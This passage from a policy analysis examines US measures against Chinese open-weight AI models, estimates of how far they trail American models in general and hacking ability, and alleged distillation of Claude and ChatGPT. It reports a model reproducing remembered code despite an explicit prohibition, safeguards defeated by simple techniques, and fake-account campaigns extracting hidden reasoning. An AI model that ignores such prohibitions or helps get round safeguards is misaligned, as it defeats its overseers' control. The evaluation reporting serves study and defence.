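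- set a standard for recording where models come from, and create an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models and other components inside a product;
- test Chinese models systematically;
- launch a national programme to build American open-weight models.

None of these would stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer support. But the committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, see a close parallel with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Congress received a warning about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove because they are harder to find, though they also say that replacing a model can take months of work, which sounds easier than replacing radio equipment across the country.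 So their comparison is a better argument for recording which models companies use than for banning the models.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". Uren says the report's warning that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models is probably true of any AI system. The committees could reply that a hidden fault is more worrying when the developer answers to a rival government. Even if Uren is right, a bill of materials would be useful, because a hospital would need to know which of its products contained Qwen if researchers found a serious flaw in the model.

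How much of this will become law is uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the two Republican chairmen will lose their positions in January. The recommended ban on Chinese models in government may survive, since members of both parties supported a similar bill in 2025.

### Copies, adapted models and attackers abroad

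A ban on private use would work mainly through organisations with something to lose. A bank, for example, employs lawyers and keeps records of its software, so it would probably comply without an inspection. Cloud companies would be an even more effective target, because few businesses own enough processors to run the largest Chinese models themselves. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

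Copies that people have already downloaded would be much harder to control. Someone can move a model to another computer without contacting its developer or a cloud company, and smaller models run on ordinary office machines. For this reason, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce.

Adapted copies are harder still to identify. Anysphere released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi. DoorDash told the House committees that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. DoorDash can therefore confirm that it has the exact file Alibaba published. But if another company fine-tunes the model and sells it under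 a new name, the hash will not match and cannot help identify where the model came from.

Even with complete records, officials would have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Two of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, for example, are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama. The DHS order would probably cover both, because DeepSeek released them. It is less clear whether the order would apply if an American company trained Llama on DeepSeek's outputs and sold the result. A broad definition could cover many American products, while a narrow one would be easy to evade.

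A ban would not affect attackers abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee's report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. Their restrictions may have protected government data, but they could not stop a criminal from using a downloaded model to attack a bank.

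The best case for limiting use is therefore that it protects the user. A power company that avoids a model with a hidden weakness is safer, even if criminals still use the model. A ban might also weaken future Chinese models by reducing their developers' revenue, but that effect is probably small for open weights, because many users download them for free.

Some analysts would rather target Chinese developers directly. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks (CNAS 2026). It recommended gathering better evidence about the models while acting to "degrade China's AI developers". The Commerce Department moved in this direction in November, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely.

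### The cost to American start-ups

Chinese state media argue that American start-ups will pay for these restrictions. Li (2026), in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology*, an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, reports that by mid-2026 the start-up Lindy was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of more than two dozen employees. Lindy switched to DeepSeek V4 to save money, and its founder, Flo Crivello, said the move had cut the cost of running its AI to a tenth. Li also cites a July letter in which 179 American founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. They wanted safeguards against specific risks and warned that broad restrictions would favour established companies.

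The DHS order does not have this effect on Lindy, which can still use DeepSeek for its private customers. But a start-up that also sells to the government might have to maintain a separate version of its product without DeepSeek.

A general ban would be much more expensive. If Lindy had to return to its old models at the old price, its costs would rise tenfold. That is probably close to the worst case, because Lindy could look for a cheaper American model, including an open-weight one. The cost of a ban therefore depends on how good the American alternatives are. The House committees themselves concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price companies want.

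Chinese commentators also say that a ban would not achieve its purpose. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes experts who argue that restrictions would expose weaknesses in American AI without halting China's progress. China has an interest in keeping American customers, but many American founders make the same complaint about cost. Their argument is strongest against a ban on all private use and has little force against keeping one company's products off a government network.

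### Building an American alternative

The simplest way to reduce that cost is to give companies other models to use. The 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American open models, and in September 2026 Congress advanced Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote them and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls this a double standard. That criticism is fair if officials announce faults in Chinese models but not the same faults in American ones. It would be less persuasive if they published results from the same tests on both, as CAISI often has.

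The House committees propose a more ambitious programme. As Uren describes it, the government would:

- give qualified American developers access to public computing power and shared facilities for testing;
- find a lawful way for them to train on the outputs of the leading American models;
- provide dependable demand by buying open-weight models for federal agencies.

The committees also suggest a prize competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Uren supports the plan because attempts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as well as the United States hoped.

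Training on the leading models' outputs is probably the most contentious part. It would be distillation, which the committees want to punish when Chinese companies do it without permission. Here, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to consent, or the government would have to compel them. Uren expects their lobbyists to object strongly. A company that has spent billions on a closed model has little reason to help a competitor give away something similar, unless the government pays it or limits which outputs the competitor can use.

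An American developer may hesitate to publish weights because rivals can host them without paying for the training. A large federal contract could help by providing some income that doesn't depend on keeping the weights private. But it would not by itself persuade a start-up to leave DeepSeek. Uren notes that access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as access to Chinese ones, so the new models would have to be cheap as well as capable.

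If the programme worked, it would make American companies less dependent on China. But an open American model that overtook the Chinese ones would also give attackers a better tool, which would strengthen the case for restricting American weights. The government could reduce this conflict by testing each model before release and holding back any with unusually dangerous abilities in hacking or biology. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary tests, which exempt open-weight models, should cover them.

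### An agreement with Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It is unclear whether open weights are on the agenda. The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent of uncertain origin attacked a power grid and each government suspected the other. But it would help mostly after something had gone wrong. If the agent were running on published Chinese weights, Beijing could share information about the model but could not recall the copies already downloaded.

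The two governments could take the dialogue further by agreeing not to let their companies publish models above some level of danger. Such an agreement would be easier to check than a limit on secret training, because each government could download the other country's published models and test them without access to its data centres.

Agreeing on the tests would be harder. The tests would have to include altered versions of a model, because fine-tuning can remove its refusals. The agreement would also fail if a developer in another country published an equally dangerous model, or if someone stole and leaked the weights.

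A bargain would require both governments to give something up. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* notes that the American and Chinese action plans both promote open models, which both countries see partly as a source of influence. A high threshold would make a bargain easier, because companies could still publish models for office work and programming. Beijing may have its own reasons to withhold some weights, since Announcement 48 proposes controls on exporting them.

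Shared evidence could help set the threshold. Just Security recommends that the United States and its allies test models together, partly because Beijing would find the results harder to dismiss as American protectionism. In a June report, CNAS had already asked the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a new Chinese system's release (CNAS, 2026). Open weights make this feasible because testers don't need the developer's permission, but they also let attackers start using the model before the assessment is finished.

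Negotiation may also conflict with the measures against Chinese companies. In the summer of 2026, industry officials expected no severe action before President Xi's September visit, according to The Decoder's account of the shelved ban. The United States could offer to drop the threat of sanctions in return for limits on dangerous releases. Beijing might bargain to avoid sanctions that disrupted a developer's supply of chips or paid services, but it would have much less reason to make a concession to avoid a ban on Americans using free weights.

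## How far Chinese open models trail the American frontier

How long a restriction can delay Chinese developers depends on how quickly they match American models. Most estimates published in 2026 put the capability lag between four and eight months. The estimates differ partly because researchers test different abilities and partly because they count the months differently.

### Measuring a lag

Researchers measure the lag by scoring open and closed models on one scale and finding the date when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. The lag is the time since that date.

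Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. The closed frontier therefore passed K2.6's level on 18 November, so K2.6 was five months behind at release.

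The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 28 May, the same calculation put K2.6 more than six months behind. Researchers usually average over a period, because the lag will look short if it is estimated just after a big Chinese release.

The lag also depends on the starting date. K2.6 is only slightly better than GPT-5, so someone could count from GPT-5's release, when an American company first roughly reached K2.6's level, and get a lag of more than eight months. The five-month figure counts from when the frontier passed that level. Both are reasonable, but readers comparing lags across studies need to know which starting date each study used.

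The scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps almost completely with Gemini 3 Pro's. To allow for this, Epoch repeatedly draws random samples of the benchmark results and recalculates every score. It treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, because a model that scores lower in 90% of the samples still counts as level. If the rule put K2.6 level with Gemini 3 Pro, the lag would be measured from 11 December 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Gemini, and the lag at release would fall from five months to a little over four.

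### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its index. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points. Both estimates use the best open model from any country, so the first also covers a time when Meta's Llama models were among the leaders.

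Four months is a low estimate from Epoch's data. The average rises to six months if an open model has to score strictly higher than a closed one to count as having caught up. Epoch also notes that the 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the same gap sounds about twice as large by that comparison.

Epoch thinks the true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading American companies do not always release their best models.

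CAISI has found longer general lags than Epoch's headline figure, though two models from two companies are too few to establish a trend. According to CAISI's summary of GLM-5.2, a 400-point lead on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves half of a set of tasks, the stronger one should solve about 91%. In its full assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, CAISI rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In the spring, it had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

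Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, includes a narrower test with a similar result. The test measures visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months.

### Hacking ability before GLM-5.3

For restrictions on dangerous capabilities, the lag in hacking matters more than the average lag across capabilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the hacking lag at four to seven months, a figure that Commey and Hedlin both cite. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways.

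The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. A technical person who knows little about security can do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 usually need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

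The second test was harder. UK AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

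V4 Pro did worse on this network than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was released. V4 Pro must therefore have trailed the frontier by more than seven months on whole attacks. The estimate of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, the best open model the institute tested, rather than V4 Pro.

The institute gives the network result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges have no staff trying to stop the intruder, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-defended company.

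Both open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but are little use if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

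The institute warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match two newer closed ones, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever observed. The Decoder reported that by July their successors, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could nearly complete the attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled. Z.ai's next model was the first good test of whether Chinese developers could make similar gains.

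### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the base model is the same and attributes all of the improvement to post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. According to Axios, Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Its hacking ability then grew faster than the company expected.

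Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. It also reports Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, which nobody had independently verified at the time. The table's GLM-5.2 scores come from My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

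| Test, as Z.ai reported it | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai drew attention to CyberGym, where its model, GLM-5.3, was slightly ahead. But finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack, and GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at the rest. The gap grew with more time. Mythos 5 completed another 66 tasks in the last four hours, while GLM-5.3 completed another 25. (Z.ai adjusted these time limits for each model's speed.) KrASIA concluded that GLM-5.3 had advanced in a narrow set of abilities but had not overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI in general.

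If Z.ai's numbers are right, the company more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench in two months without training a new base model. A lag in one skill can therefore shrink much faster than a general average would suggest, because a developer can train for that skill directly.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 was announced. If CAISI is right, Z.ai reproduced a large part of that month's jump in capability after about the usual delay.

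#### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, an older model than the Mythos 5 in Z.ai's table. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 12% of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 14%. If the attempts were independent, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the figures would also be consistent with Mythos Preview being several percentage points better.

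These rates are much lower than the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for the same benchmark. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while Z.ai presumably counted partial progress or used a different set-up, so the two companies' numbers aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic also tested models on 100 internal tasks that require taking full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on four, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all of them. Four successes are weak evidence, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 had moved beyond the American frontier of February 2026. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40.

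The safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI found similar problems in GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. These rates matter most for people who don't know how to remove a model's refusals themselves.

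Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own strongest hacking models, so a finding that an unrestricted rival is dangerous suits its policy position. But it also sells those models and gains nothing commercially by telling customers that a free Chinese download is nearly as good as Mythos Preview. The capability results are more believable because CAISI's estimate gives roughly the same date. Anthropic's comparison of safeguards calls for more caution because the company tested its own product against a competitor's.

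#### Irregular's simulated attacks

The security firm Irregular got a less dramatic result when it tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a way into a simulated network, carry out a series of dependent steps and recover from mistakes. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

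The leading closed models did far better. GPT-6 Astra completed nine scenarios out of ten, according to The Straits Times, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. Irregular did not use identical tests, so the ratio of the scores would be misleading. Still, a model that completes only 3 of 13 scenarios even once is clearly some way behind one that completes nearly all of its scenarios.

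Help Net Security also reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression Irregular had already observed in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In carrying out whole attacks, GLM-5.3 trails closed models by about eight months if it is near the start of that progression, and by less if it is further along.

#### Epoch's results

In October, Epoch published a separate index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models and level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. This estimate conflicts with Anthropic's comparison, at least if Anthropic's tests represent hacking as a whole.

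Later that month, Epoch AI researchers tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the time between a developer publishing the code for a security fix and sending users the update. Epoch reports that the model turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A model that is months behind the frontier can therefore still threaten software that millions of people use.

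### Why the estimates disagree

Five outside organisations tested GLM-5.3 or its predecessor within a few months of each other, and their results imply lags of about four to eight months behind the American frontier. The estimates differ partly because the organisations set different tasks. GLM-5.3 looks closest to the frontier at finding flaws, further behind at exploiting them, and furthest behind at carrying out a whole attack. UK AISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which trailed by four months on short tasks and almost seven on a simulated network.

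Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and one model completes each step 99% of the time while another manages 95%. If every step must succeed, the first model completes the whole attack about 82% of the time (0.99^20) and the second about 36% (0.95^20). Real attacks allow some recovery from mistakes, so the gap may be smaller in practice, but this helps explain how a model can be nearly level with another on a benchmark and far behind it on a complete job.

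A developer can also train for the benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 essay by Nathan Lambert, discusses the suspicion that Chinese companies do this so heavily that their models perform worse in real use than their scores imply. Training a model on realistic hacking tasks, as Z.ai did, isn't cheating, and it may produce skills that attackers can use. But it can raise scores on similar tests more than ability on unfamiliar problems. Private tests are harder to train for, which may be one reason Irregular's result is less favourable to GLM-5.3 than Z.ai's own.

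Models sometimes remember the answers too. In a separate experiment, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had probably seen the original code during training, so it could compare the altered version with what it remembered. According to Help Net Security, code reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of them it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

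This makes it less certain that GLM-5.3 can find flaws in unfamiliar software. It doesn't necessarily mean the lag is longer, because Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models. Memory distorts the comparison only if open or closed models rely on it more than the other group does, and nobody has published a figure for that difference.

The other major source of disagreement is whether to measure the lag from when models are finished or when they are released. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Interconnects argues that this "massively flatters the Chinese labs", because customers compare Z.ai's newest work with models the American companies finished long before. If an American company has used a model internally for three months before announcing it, a four-month lag between announcements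 means a seven-month lag in development.

The right date to measure the lag from depends on the question. For judging which country is ahead in research, it is the date a company first has a working model. For a programme like Project Glasswing, it is the date defenders get access. For a rule against publishing weights, it is the date an American company would have published them, so the delay the rule causes will often be shorter than any of these lags.

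The lag also depends on whether it is measured to a model's announcement or to the release of its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, a gap equal to more than a tenth of a four-month lag. The release date is the one that matters for a weight restriction, because an attacker has no copy to modify until then.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The best evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from UK AISI. It measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the two it tested in 2026. It used the same 70 tasks for both years so that it could compare them. But outsiders can't check the earlier evaluations, which were internal, and the newer range depends on only two models.

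On Epoch's index of general ability, the distance between Chinese open models and the American frontier appears to have changed little. The average lag rose from three months to four, and the average gap from 7 points to 8. With Epoch's margin of error, the newer gap could be anywhere from 7 to 11 points, so it may not have grown. The two averages also cover very different lengths of time, one nearly three years and the other five months.

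CAISI's hacking results suggest that the lag held steady at about four months over the summer. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and later found a similar lag for GLM-5.3. American models improved unusually quickly between those two reference points, so Z.ai had to improve quickly to keep the lag from growing. GLM-5.3 greatly weakens the earlier, reasonable doubt that an open model could follow Mythos Preview so soon. However, Barry's estimate and Irregular's scenarios suggest that Z.ai may have matched only part of what the American models could do.

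These studies should not be combined into one trend. UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, and Epoch estimated six to seven in October, but the difference must come mostly from the tests rather than from a widening gap. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 at about the same point on the American timeline where UK AISI's short tasks had put GLM-5.2, even though Z.ai's newer model is clearly better at hacking.

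A steady lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. If the frontier advances by one point a month, a developer four months behind is four points behind. If progress doubles in speed and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to eight points. Defenders still have four months to prepare, but for a larger change.

None of these estimates covers biological weapons, where a lag of a few months might matter most. CAISI's finding about sensitive biology questions concerns what GLM-5.2 refuses to answer, and provides little evidence of how useful its answers would be. UK AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other abilities. A government that wanted to restrict weights because of biological risks would need to measure the lag in biological capabilities separately.

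The estimates may also be out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after all of these studies, and Epoch AI had not added a newer lag estimate to its list by 26 November. It is unknown whether the model has narrowed the gap.

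## How much Chinese progress depends on American models and chips

The estimates of the capability lag all cover periods when Chinese developers could query hosted American models and rent American chips abroad. American companies are trying to block the queries, and a government rule has restricted the rentals since 19 November 2026. If Chinese developers depend heavily on either, the United States can lengthen the lag by limiting that access, without Beijing's cooperation, and a weight restriction would then cause a longer delay.

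### What a stronger model's outputs can transfer

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. The teacher may be expensive to query, but the developer can reuse each answer repeatedly. A former Alibaba engineer said this makes distillation attractive to companies short of computing power, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The investigation also describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples.

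A student model often learns more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its answers, because the steps in solving a mathematics problem show a method it can imitate, while the final answer alone helps little with the next problem. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to hide their models' full reasoning, and much of the distillation they complain about consisted of attempts to extract it. A teacher can also act as a reward model, which scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Just Security describes DeepSeek using Claude in effect this way.

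Distillation can't replace pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text that gives a model most of its knowledge. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved 151 million exchanges. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they contained about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would come to about a tenth. But 151 million examples is a lot for fine-tuning, since DeepSeek made its six small R1 models with 800,000.

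A student model that only imitates its teacher is also unlikely to get far past it. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation may end up waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Reinforcement learning offers a way past this limit, because a program can reward a correct solution that the teacher would never have found.

### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic first accused Chinese developers by name in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* reports the company's figures of 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through more than 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked other traffic to MiniMax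 partly because the timing fitted MiniMax's product plans.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, gave much larger numbers and accused seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the totals for four of the laboratories.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
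|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | more than 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic said the Alibaba traffic came from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, which all added the same instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning. Alibaba allegedly used the results to fine-tune three generations of Qwen. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot's customers allegedly received Claude's replies while believing they were using Kimi. If so, some people liked Kimi's hosted service because of Claude's replies, though this would not affect anyone running the downloaded weights.

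*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a more limited accusation that OpenAI made on 30 September. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*, OpenAI had found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts designed to expose hidden reasoning. It believed a core group was associated with Moonshot but was not sure all the users belonged to the same group. The campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so most of the activity probably came too late to help K3, though it could have helped a later model.

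The US government has supported the American companies. In July it accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). On 8 September the FBI and two other agencies named six Chinese developers that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

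Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance, and told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November. This could be true even if Moonshot had also queried Claude millions of times. China's commerce ministry rejected the American agencies' accusations as lacking a factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

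The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is about fake accounts, stolen payment cards and breaches of contract. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the allegations, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. But the accusations are specific, the two rivals have made similar ones, and Chinese researchers have openly described smaller projects of the same kind. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place, though the exact totals may be wrong.

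### How much of the progress distillation explains

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded in their November report that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They also blamed American companies for supplying training data to Chinese developers. According to Yeni Şafak, these companies include data-labelling firms, which pay people to write and check examples. Detecting fake accounts would not stop this separate American input.

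A US official went further and told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate that would settle the matter. A good one would compare two copies of the same base model, one trained with Claude's outputs and one without, and only the developers can do that with their own models.

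The number of exchanges is a poor substitute because some may have been duplicates or failed attempts, and some had another purpose. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to develop training infrastructure and research model design. This would have helped Alibaba even if it had never trained on Claude's answers.

GLM-5.3's hacking ability is some evidence that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. Anthropic has observed no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public, yet in its own tests GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.3 completed a few of Anthropic's internal hacking tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed. Z.ai also allegedly extracted reasoning from the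 newer Opus 4.8, which may have been more useful for training. Still, a good part of GLM-5.3's improvement probably came from practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments.

In an April memo quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, White House adviser Michael Kratsios made the narrower claim that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, some of the benefit to Chinese developers is higher benchmark scores without more capable models, so blocking distillation would lower their scores more than it would reduce the danger from their weights.

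Blocking distillation is also difficult. When Anthropic banned the accounts in one network, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude from companies that resell access to it. But the defences seem to be having some effect. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had found it increasingly difficult to get training data from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. One company's defences will do little to lengthen the lag if distilling a rival's model works nearly as well.

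A Chinese company could most easily train on an American model's outputs if the model's weights were published, because the developer could not hide the model's reasoning and the company could generate as many examples as its chips allowed. Restricting weights might therefore also slow Chinese developers, provided the withheld model was better than their own.

### Why the largest training runs need so many chips

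A common rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Larger models usually need more text, so compute rises faster than model size. A mixture-of-experts design limits compute by keeping N small.

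The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times as much compute as V3, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. At V3's efficiency, a run of that size would take about 17 million chip-hours, or nearly 8,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips for three months. A developer can't easily spread those chips across twenty unconnected buildings, because each chip calculates changes to the weights from its share of the text, and the chips must combine their results before the next step.

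Post-training can need far less computing power than pretraining. DeepSeek's extra training for R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. The proportion has probably risen since, as developers do more reinforcement learning, but a company that already has a good base model can still improve it without repeating pretraining.

### Renting American chips abroad

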